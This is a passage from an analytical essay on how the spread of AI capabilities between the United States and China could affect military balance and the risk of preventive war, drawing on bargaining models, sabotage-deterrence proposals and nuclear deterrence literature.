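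Some Chinese specialists are unimpressed by the PLA's AI so far. In July 2026, researchers from the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, wrote that Chinese military models mostly answer questions and generate content, perform well below foreign ones, and are still only being explored for use in attacks. According to Segye Ilbo's *중 연구진 “중국 군사용 AI, 외국에 비해 성능 크게 떨어져*, they also described a shortage of specialists, since experts hired from industry know too little about military operations. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, which reviewed 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, found that Chinese writers were already worried about being behind. People who want their government to spend more have a reason to stress its weaknesses, so these complaints may be somewhat exaggerated.

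Chinese state television gives a more favorable account, which also calls for some skepticism. In August 2026 it reported that the air force had used a planning system to choose targets and sequence attacks for more than 100 tactical units in a large exercise. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that one soldier supervised about 200 drones in a test in January. A Taiwan-based analyst told Defense News that China may have passed the United States in AI for drone swarms. However, Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University said Chinese academics write openly that China cannot currently close the overall gap in military AI.

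There is evidence of far more use by the American military. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, said in September 2026 that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, its platform for frontier models. Before that, perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department used AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. These figures don't measure use in combat, but the United States has also used AI in war. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Defense News that AI played a key role in identifying targets and planning missions in the Iran war.

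The Pentagon has its own obstacles to using American companies' models. Its contract with OpenAI gives it access to the company's models only through the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut that connection early in a war. CSET's *Reports* identify the government's process for authorising new software as a major barrier to getting secure systems to the forces quickly. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks, but when it refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

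On balance, the United States appears to be ahead in adoption as well as in models, except perhaps in drone swarms. The comparison is rough because it sets American user numbers and wartime experience against Chinese requests and exercises. Chang (2025) complained in *Artificial Intelligence and the US-China Balance of Power* that the debate suffers from imprecise concepts and scarce data, and it still does.

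### If the follower in models is ahead in adoption or manufacturing

If China's military adopts AI faster than America's, however, closing the gap between their models could make the two militaries less equal. The leader's head start in deploying a capability is its lead in models plus the rival's adoption time, minus its own. The next table assumes that American forces take 24 months to adopt a new capability, and compares Chinese models lagging by seven months with Chinese models lagging by four. All the figures are invented.

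| Rival's adoption time | Head start in the field, 7-month lag | Head start in the field, 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | Leader by 19 months | Leader by 16 months |
| 24 months | Leader by 7 months | Leader by 4 months |
| 20 months | Leader by 3 months | Level |
| 12 months | Rival by 5 months | Rival by 8 months |

In the first row, faster diffusion barely changes a large American advantage. In the third row, it produces the parity described in the argument. In the last row, the rival was already ahead in the field, and diffusion puts it further ahead. The second premise therefore holds only if the leader in models is also ahead in the field.

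Manufacturing can have the same effect. If software spreads freely but factories don't, the side with more factories gains an advantage, because an autopilot for drones is more useful to a country that can build a million drones than to one that can build ten thousand. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones. According to an American naval intelligence slide that became public in 2023, its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times that of the United States, though most of that capacity builds merchant ships. CSET's *Compete* describes a Chinese push for "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, drones and other machines.

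In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate AI races between the United States and China, including one to bring AI into national security organisations. A country's position in one race is a poor guide to its position in another. The United States still has better submarines and much more experience of war, so a Chinese lead in drones would not by itself make China the stronger power. But that lead could decide a war close to the Chinese coast, where American forces would be operating far from home.

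### Whether equals are less likely to fight

Even if diffusion made the two militaries equal, it would reduce the risk of war only if the third premise is true, and scholars have disagreed about that for decades. According to balance-of-power theory, strong states attack when nobody can stop them, and equality deters them because it makes victory doubtful.

Power transition theorists, beginning with A. F. K. Organski in 1958, argue instead that war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state in power. In their view, the dominant state has little need to fight because it wrote most of the international rules and benefits from them. A much weaker state may be unhappy with the rules but has no hope of winning.

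Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980), using 20 cases of rivalry between the strongest powers since 1860. In ten cases the challenger was overtaking the leader, and five of those ended in war. None of the other ten did, including six in which the rivals were roughly equal but neither was overtaking. Twenty cases are very few, and they are not independent, because each world war involved several pairs of rivals. The six peaceful cases between equals also suggest that parity by itself did not cause the wars.

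The main disagreement is about whether the stronger state would use its advantage to attack. Parity restrains a state that would, but if the stronger state is content with what it has, parity just gives its rival some hope of winning. American history offers examples for both sides. The United States has attacked much weaker countries, including Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026. But it has been far stronger than China for most of the period since 1949 and has fought it only once, in Korea, after Chinese troops intervened there.

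Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case that spreading a dangerous technology can prevent war. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful. Leaders often start conventional wars because they misjudge how much they will lose. He thought they could hardly make that mistake with nuclear weapons, because even a reckless leader can see that gaining a province is not worth losing several cities.

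Scott Sagan replied that military organisations, and not just rational leaders, control the weapons. Officers may favour attacking a rival before the rival is ready. They may also fail to protect their forces against a first strike, or follow routines that cause accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the US Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a California base where other missiles had just received nuclear warheads. Soviet observers could have mistaken the test for an attack.

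Waltz's argument supports the third premise less than it seems to. He thought a small nuclear force could deter a much larger one if enough of it would survive to do unacceptable damage in retaliation, so the two sides need not be equal. His argument also relies on that damage being obvious in advance. Nobody knows how much damage an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would do, and the defender may already have fixed the flaw it exploits. Finally, Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread gradually rather than rapidly, while AI capabilities have been spreading between the United States and China within months.

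Sagan's concern about organisations applies more directly to AI. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA wants AI systems that support decisions partly because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgement. Officers whose superiors doubt their judgement may struggle to overrule these systems. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on them could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

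### What statistical studies of past wars found

*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 to see what distinguished those that went to war. When Bremer examined seven factors one at a time, pairs with a large difference in power fought less, which favours power transition theory, but this was the weakest of the seven effects. When he considered the factors together, six conditions made war more likely. Neither state being overwhelmingly stronger ranked fifth, well behind sharing a border.

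Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, points out that one sentence in Bremer's paper reverses the sign of the effect reported in his tables and conclusion. Ray reasonably decides that the tables are right.

Bremer counted a difference in power as large only if one state had more than ten times the capabilities of the other. The ratio between the United States and China is far smaller. His result compares pairs like Germany and France with pairs like Germany and Luxembourg, so it can't show whether China would be more or less dangerous at 90 per cent of American strength than at 70.

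Ray also compared a dozen later statistical analyses, most of them about whether democracies fight each other. Eleven included the ratio of the two states' capabilities. Eight found less conflict between unequal pairs, two found no significant effect, and one found the reverse. Most of the analyses studied militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Bremer had found that some factors affect disputes and wars differently. Ray's main complaint is that researchers add so many control variables at once that nobody can tell which one changed the result.

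*State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (Gibler 2017) gives a reason to doubt that parity causes even the disputes. States tend to appear in clusters, as when an empire breaks up, and states in a cluster develop in similar conditions. Neighbours are therefore often about equally strong, and their relative strength changes little over time. Neighbours also have more to quarrel about than distant states do. When Gibler accounted for the conditions in which states came into being, the link between parity and disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no relationship between parity and wars.

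The total power of a pair of states also affects the risk of war. In Håvard Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* (2008), unequal pairs appear to be less prone to conflict, but larger and more powerful states fight more. A state that builds up its forces to get further ahead therefore lowers the risk by widening the gap and raises it by adding to the pair's total power. A rival that catches up makes the pair both more equal and more powerful in total. AI that strengthens both militaries might raise the risk even if the balance between them never changed.

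These results are a weak guide to the risk of war between two nuclear powers. Great powers have fought each other about once a decade over the past five centuries, according to Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, but arguably not since 1945. Bremer's data stop in 1965, when only five states had tested nuclear weapons. Wars between nuclear powers have been too rare for statistics to show how parity affects the risk of one. The long peace could be due to nuclear weapons, or to something else that changed after 1945.

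Researchers also usually measure power with an index made up of military spending, troop numbers, iron and steel production, energy use, urban population and total population. It leaves out nuclear weapons and computing power. By 2007 China scored well above the United States on the index, a ranking few defence planners would have accepted.

*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter from an online course, describes an alternative to the standard ratio by Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel (2019), who used machine learning to estimate each side's chance of winning. The chapter adds that the various measures of power are strongly correlated, so switching measures rarely changes a result much. But Carroll and Kenkel found the standard ratio barely better than guessing at predicting how disputes end. If the ratio is that poor a measure of who would win, studies that use it have not really tested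 whether evenly matched states fight less.

### Why parity alone settles little

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) addresses why wars happen even though they are costly. Because of those costs, there should nearly always be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Robert Powell later applied this approach to the balance of power and found that the danger of war depends on how far the existing settlement differs from what each side could expect to get by fighting.

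Suppose two states disagree over something worth 100 points, the winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each of them 10. A state gains by attacking if

its chance of winning × 100 − 10 > its present share

| Rival's present share | Rival's chance of winning | Who gains by attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | Nobody |
| 30 | 50% | The rival, which expects 40 |
| 50 | 30% | The leader, which expects 60 |
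| 50 | 50% | Nobody |

Military parity is peaceful in the last row but dangerous in the second, because there the two states are equally strong yet share the benefits 70 to 30. The leader could still avoid war by raising the rival's share to between 40 and 60, if it were willing and the rival trusted it to keep its word.

Some evidence supports this view. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study with their better measure of power, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with fewer benefits had far more power than the other.

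Diffusion could move the United States and China from the first row to the second. If AI improved China's chances in a war over Taiwan while the island's status stayed the same, China would have more reason to attack. But someone who thinks the present settlement already gives China more than it could win in a war should worry more about the third row, and would expect diffusion to make war less likely. Even people who agree on every fact about AI can reach different conclusions here if they disagree about what China wants and how strong it already is.

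Both states must also judge their chances similarly. In the example, if each thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 55 points from a war, and no division of 100 points can give both that much. In general, a peaceful bargain becomes impossible when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 100 per cent by more than the combined cost of war, which here is 20 points.

Mistakes about relative strength can be more serious when the two sides are evenly matched. If the chance of winning follows the usual S-shaped curve as relative strength increases, an error that makes a state with a 50 per cent chance of winning believe it has 62 per cent would make a state with a 90 per cent chance believe it has only about 94. When one side is much stronger, both can be quite wrong about how much stronger it is and still agree on who would win.

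### Whether AI makes relative power harder to judge

Satellite images show how many ships and missile silos a country has, but not what its AI systems can do. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI might make important scientific discoveries inside a data centre, with almost nothing for outsiders to observe. A rival would then lose the warning signs it has traditionally relied on, such as test flights and large construction projects. CNAS suggests that other countries might also be unable to observe the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

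Outsiders already lack basic facts about China's AI capabilities. Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that it is unclear which AI models the PLA uses. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not made public.

A government that knew its rival's models perfectly could still misjudge what they would do in a war. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning, where some military moves look good at first and turn out badly only several steps later. A side whose AI plans far enough ahead will see the danger, but a side whose AI plans one step less may make the move. A small gap in ability may therefore have no effect for years and then suddenly matter a great deal, and neither side can be sure in advance when that will happen.

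AI could also help governments see each other more clearly. Pruet and colleagues suggest that it may become good at working out secrets from unprotected information, which would make surprises harder to prepare. The PLA has a similar aim in requesting tools that follow world events from open sources. But Probasco and colleagues think the United States may have to find new ways of signalling to China if AI systems interpret its actions before any Chinese official does. Such a system might mistake a troop movement meant as a warning for preparation for an attack.

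Diffusion makes it easier for each side to assess the other's AI models, which is one part of comparing their military strength. Because China publishes most of its best models, the American government can download and test them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chinese researchers can also learn a good deal from the American models that companies sell. Neither side can examine the other's military training, data or procedures this way, and these probably matter more in a war.

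China has had a better view of these than the United States has. It could watch how the United States used AI against Iran, and Davis sees no reason why the PLA won't learn from it. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so American analysts have to judge it from exercises, state television and procurement requests.

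## When a shifting balance tempts a state to attack first

As long as the balance of power between two states stays the same, there is usually some settlement that both prefer to war. AI diffusion can change the balance, and a state that expects to be weaker next year may do better by fighting this year. This would be a preventive attack, which differs from a pre-emptive attack, where a state strikes first because its enemy seems about to attack.

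### Why a promise may not be enough

Both states would gain if the rising one promised not to exploit its future strength and the declining one could believe it. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that this deal can fail because nobody could enforce it. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand more, and the other will have to concede. He calls this a commitment problem, and it can arise even if each state knows exactly what the other wants and how strong it is. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept.

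Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans against Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but no one could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fearon thinks this made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

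A small example shows how large the decline has to be. Two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles who gets it in both. The declining state would win a war with probability p in the first period and p′ in the second, and a war in either period reduces its payoff by c.

If it attacks now, it can expect 2p − c. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising state has to offer only what the other could expect from fighting then, which is p′ − c. The declining state therefore attacks if

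2p − c > 1 + p′ − c, which means 2p − 1 > p′.

With p at 0.8 and a war cost of 0.2, the left side is 0.6. A fall in p to 0.5 leads to war, but a fall to 0.7 doesn't. The first two rows of the table show these cases, and the other two change the war cost.

| Chance of winning, now and later | Cost of war, now and later | Value of attacking | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
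| 0.8, then 0.5 | 0.2, then 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | War |
| 0.8, then 0.7 | 0.2, then 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Peace |
| 0.8, then 0.7 | 0.2, then 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | War |
| 0.8, then 0.5 | 0.7, then 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

The third row matters for AI because a rival that learns to shut down power grids might be hardly more likely to win a war but could make it much more painful. That alone can tempt the other side to fight early. In the fourth row, war is so painful that the declining state would rather accept nothing in the second period than fight. War between nuclear powers would probably fit this case, unless AI could protect the attacker from retaliation.

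The cost of war cancels out of the formula only if it is the same in both periods and no larger than p′, both states know the odds, and the rising state makes the final offer. If the declining state made that offer instead, it could also claim what its rival would save by not fighting. With a cost of 0.2 on each side, waiting would then be worth 1.7 in the first row, and there would be no war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the declining state this advantage, over an unlimited number of periods. If war destroys a fraction d of what is in dispute, and the states are patient, the declining state fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by an amount Δ such that

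Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the fall must exceed 25 percentage points. Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately.

A first-strike advantage can lead to pre-emptive war. If striking first improves a state's chances, holding back gives that advantage to its enemy, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Hacking could create such an advantage, since an attack that relies on a secret software flaw works only until the other side fixes it. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out peace on their own. Even in July 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds none who concluded that this made war unavoidable.

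### Either side can be the one in decline

Fast diffusion can tempt the leading state to attack. If American AI gave the United States an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and Washington expected China to catch up soon, the United States would be in the first row of the table. With slower diffusion, it would be in the second.

Blocked diffusion can tempt the follower to attack first. Suppose China has a 40 per cent chance of winning now and expects 20 per cent once American AI pulls away. In the two-period example, it would still wait, because a state without a better than even chance never gains by attacking. But China would fear permanent inferiority, which two periods represent poorly. If the dispute lasts five periods or more, China does better by attacking at once. A longer dispute also makes the leader more aggressive. With four periods or more, even a fall in its chance of winning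 from 80 to 70 per cent is enough for war.

If the odds of winning a war never change, neither state has a preventive reason to attack, however lopsided the balance. On this theory, the safest rate of diffusion is the one that keeps the military balance steady, even if the two sides are unequal. If AI progress speeds up, a constant lag in months becomes a widening gap in ability. A takeoff could therefore frighten China even if its average lag of four to eight months never grew.

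In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS divides the rivalry into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. A follower should be most tempted to attack in the second phase, before the leader can use its new strength, and a leader in the third, before the follower catches up. CNAS warns that the phases might blur together, because AGI might arrive gradually and out of outsiders' sight. A government could then believe it was in the second phase when it was already in the third.

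### How soon the rival will catch up

Fearon and Powell mostly treat the shift in power as certain. In AI, neither country knows when the other will reach a given capability. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model a state that has a new military technology while its rival is still trying to get it. The rival has some chance of succeeding in each period. With the terms rearranged, their condition for war is

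λ(S − C) × δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + c

Here λ is the rival's chance of getting the technology in the next period, S is how far the leader's chance of winning would then fall, C is the two sides' total cost of war, c is the leader's share of it, p is the leader's present chance of winning, and δ is how much a benefit next period is worth today. If C is larger than S, the leader never attacks, however close the rival is to getting the technology.

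The next table applies this to invented figures. The leader's chance of winning is 80 per cent now and would fall to 50 per cent, the two sides bear equal costs, and a benefit loses 1 per cent of its value for each month of delay.

| Expected wait until the rival has the technology | The leader attacks if war would destroy less than |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 4% of what is in dispute |
| 5 years | 14% |
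| 7 months | 28% |
| 4 months | 29% |

Cutting the lag from five years to seven months doubles the losses the leader would accept to attack first. Cutting it again to four months makes almost no difference, because at seven months the leader already expects to lose its advantage very soon. If these figures are anything like right, AI already spreads between the United States and China fast enough to create most of the temptation to attack first that a shorter lag could create.

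A shorter lead might even make war less likely. Bas and Coe assume that the leader's advantage is just as large however briefly the leader holds it. But an AI lead may take months to become a military one, because armed forces have to adopt the technology, so a state with only a four-month lead would have less to defend. It would also have very little time to prepare for war. Capabilities that are useful immediately, such as hacking, are an exception.

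Bas and Coe apply their model to the Musket Wars in New Zealand. European ships reached the northern coast first in the early nineteenth century, and the Māori tribes there traded for muskets. They then raided tribes further south that had none. The wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes fought when they did because they expected the traders to reach everyone else soon. The timing fits, but Bas and Coe infer this motive more than they document it, and the northern tribes' much better weapons gave them a reason to raid in any case.

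They also find that a leading state may reasonably delay an attack until its rival is close to success, because war is destructive. The rival may then succeed earlier than expected, and the leading state misses its chance. The absence of preventive attacks so far is therefore weak evidence that a leading state would let a rival catch up.

In Bas and Coe's model, war can break out even before either side has the technology. A state may attack because it expects to lose the race or expects the winner to start a war. Bas and Coe illustrate this with the Six-Day War of 1967, drawing on research that gives Israel's nuclear programme a larger part in the war's origins than earlier historians did. They acknowledge that many of these claims are controversial.

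Neither the United States nor China has superintelligence, so this last case applies to it. Bas and Coe think such wars should be rare, because states seldom know what the next technology will do and most new weapons change the balance only modestly. If so, uncertainty about superintelligence would make an attack less likely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps directly challenges this view. She argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI is the main danger, because each side may misjudge the other, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners.

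Much depends on what governments assume when they are uncertain. A government that has never heard of superintelligence will assume that next year's models will resemble this year's, while one whose president believes that whoever wins AI wins everything may assume the worst about a rival's secret project.

### Whether secrecy makes an attack more likely

Bas and Coe find that a rival can protect itself by hiding its progress. If the leader could watch every step, it would know when the rival was about to succeed and would have the strongest reason to attack then. If the leader can see nothing, it is never sure that the rival is close to success, so it may keep waiting.

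*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state chooses, rather than economic growth, which it can't easily control. If an adversary could see the investment perfectly, it could deter it by threatening war. If the investment can be hidden, the state may try to complete it before the adversary can react. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the investment exists. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, is an example.

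Bas and Coe assume that everyone knows the rival has a programme and that only its progress is hidden. That describes AI today, when both countries are openly trying to build better models. Debs and Monteiro instead study uncertainty about whether a programme exists at all, which would become the main question if the two countries agreed to pause.

During a pause, one side might therefore attack a rival that had kept its word, a danger that open competition doesn't have. Inspections reduce this danger only if they are thorough. In Gan's example, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would still miss most violations, so a clean report would do little to reassure a nervous government.

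### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They argued that if a country tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks on training runs at first and, in the extreme case, by destroying data centres. Expecting this, no country would try. They called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and combined it with efforts to keep AI capabilities from terrorists and to stay competitive.

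Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises and gives his own probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

1. China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone gets superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. The United States backs down and doesn't risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

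Multiplying these figures together gives a chance of about 25 per cent that threatened or actual sabotage stops the United States from building superintelligence alone. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China's attacks succeed in causing a delay and the United States does not back down. Delaney doesn't calculate this second number, but it is the more worrying one. Even in that case, all-out war might not follow, because the United States could carry on in hardened or underground data centres without fighting back on a large scale. The figures are one analyst's judgement and aren't based on data.

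Diffusion mainly affects the first premise. If China expects to have nearly the same AI soon after the United States does, it has less reason to think the United States could disempower it. Delaney complicates the second premise by arguing that Russia might have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, since it has no other way to compete. Spreading AI to China would not reassure Russia and might alarm it.

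Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney reports the opposite view, that computing power is concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to damage. They may be considering sabotage with different aims, since a cyberattack or a cut cable could delay a training run without destroying a country's AI industry.

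Mazarr's objection about timing is harder to answer. AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch is in nuclear deterrence, so each government would be watching the other for a moment that neither could define, and might start a war over a misreading. The leading state could also expand its data centres gradually, never giving its rival a clear reason to act. Supporters can reply that deterrence sometimes works without a precise line. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if it knew NATO never would.

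Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because the sabotage proposal relies on each side's readiness to attack first, while the nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of simple games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI. The first game assumes that sabotage is the better choice for each country, so its result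 is little evidence that this is true. A government that expected sabotage to fail, or to bring severe retaliation, would face different payoffs.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the political conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to three scenarios for the development of AGI. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they think a state would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

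Most of the AI debate is about the second kind of attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that a follower facing an American monopoly might attack, which is a reason to let AI spread. Burdette and Demelash's ranking is a reason not to, at least in relative terms, since a monopolist attacks because its advantage is about to spread. The two-period example suggests one reason for the ranking. Only a state that would probably win now gains by attacking, and a country with the world's only AGI is more likely to be in that position than a country without one.

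Other writers think the risk is higher. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a similar argument to people who want the United States to race. They argue that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states will do whatever they must to survive. If both assumptions are true, China would probably go to great lengths to stop the United States from winning. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the assumptions, which removes much of the reason to race.

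In Powell's theory, the risk also depends on how abruptly power shifts. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made as much progress as it otherwise would in a century. No navy plans for progress that fast, and a government that saw it coming would have much more reason to act early than one facing the usual slow improvement.

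The expectations of China's leaders are therefore crucial, but there is little evidence about them. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts don't see a moment approaching when China would be at a profound disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual, and think using AI throughout the economy is as important as having the best model. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might be taken by surprise, which would make a preventive attack less likely but a panicked reaction later more likely.

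These are outsiders' readings of Chinese opinion, and they may be going out of date. Mazarr wrote in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. By September, China's minister of state security was publicly warning about the cyber capabilities of American models, though that is a much weaker concern than a belief that the United States is about to dominate China.

Chinese officials may also see a private company's progress as the American state's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military writers, in reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American power. If that habit persists, a statement by OpenAI or Anthropic about its plans could alarm Beijing even if the Pentagon had no part in them.

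American analysts are already considering attacks by the United States. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first. Theft would be a form of diffusion, and a follower may lose much less by stealing from a rival that has a monopoly than by going to war with it.

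### Ways to make an attack less tempting

The leader in AI could prevent the follower's decline by sharing AI with it. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, much as European powers that gained territory sometimes let others gain some too. Bas and Coe doubt that this works when a technology is decisive. A gift made in advance doesn't stop the coming shift, so the other side will soon want another, and gifts large enough to matter could threaten the giver's survival. AI is a partial exception because the leader could share the technology causing the shift. But the leader would then bring about its own decline, and a government willing to attack to keep its advantage is unlikely to give it away.

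In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller of RAND sorts the other options into three groups: making an attack fail, threatening to punish it, and making peace more attractive. Threatening punishment is less effective against cyberattacks and sabotage, because a country can't easily retaliate if it doesn't know who did it.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make attacks more likely to fail by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, whichever country is ahead. The two-period example shows why this could work. If better defences cut the attacker's present chance of success from 0.8 to 0.7, an expected fall to 0.5 no longer leads to war, because 2p − 1 is then 0.4, which is below 0.5. The declining state's own defences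 also help, because they raise its later chance of success.

Resilience takes time to build, however, and a rival that sees American data centres moving underground may decide to strike before the work is finished. Resilience also weakens deterrence by sabotage, removing one of China's ways of holding the United States back, which could make Beijing more fearful about the long run. Delaney points out that people who want China to be able to stop a reckless American project should prefer vulnerable data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, while those who want the United States to win the race should prefer hardened ones.

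Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, watch each other closely, and keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give either side complete dominance. If he is right, the balance of power shifts only slightly in any one period, and the commitment problem is mild.

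He admits that this could change if a single sharp threshold appeared. Gradual progress in models could also produce a sudden result, for instance if a new model could break a code that its predecessor could not. A state that comes to fear for its survival will break a promise not to attack, so that promise has the same flaw as a promise not to exploit future strength.

Patell and Guest address that flaw by asking how the United States could convince China that it would not use superintelligence to threaten China's survival. They see two difficulties. The first is that a penalty large enough to bind the United States today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer and more powerful. The second is that intentions change, so China might trust the present American government and still doubt the next one, or doubt that any government would stay modest after gaining overwhelming power.

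Public promises are the simplest method, since leaders who break their word lose credibility. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if doing so worked, and foreign governments would have little power to punish one. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would remove the option. Delaney mentions a related idea, which is to instruct American AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the systems had the rule and obeyed it.

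Still, the promise doesn't have to be perfect. Patell and Guest observe that China might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If Beijing thought there was an even chance that each claim was true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. A promise that reduced the last figure from a half to a quarter would reduce the overall chance to one in sixteen. Whether that is low enough to keep China from attacking depends on how much it would lose by doing so, and a state that attacks a nuclear power stands to lose a great deal.

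Limited pressure may also be an alternative to war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. Containing the rival somewhat makes it less worthwhile for a hostile rival to pretend to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes more believable. In the model, this avoids preventive war even when the shift in power is large, unless the declining state already knows that the rival's goals are incompatible with its own. American chip controls could serve this purpose if Washington fears that China will catch up. But the same controls may convince Beijing that the United States means to keep China behind permanently, which is the fear that tempts a follower to attack.

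Diffusion makes promises of restraint easier to believe in one respect. Patell and Guest note that if China expects to catch up eventually, it needs to trust the United States only until then. Future American presidents would find it much easier to keep a promise for seven months than to keep one forever.

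## What a large AI gap would do to nuclear deterrence

A declining state has little reason to attack a nuclear rival, because retaliation would harm it far more than the decline would. A large AI lead could remove that restraint if it let the leading state destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. A LawAI commentary argues that nuclear deterrence, not AGI itself, is the most important element of the AGI race.

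Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, point out that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to coerce either country. They expect that an AI lead would likewise bring great economic and military advantages but would not let the leader dominate a rival that could retaliate.

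### What a disarming strike requires

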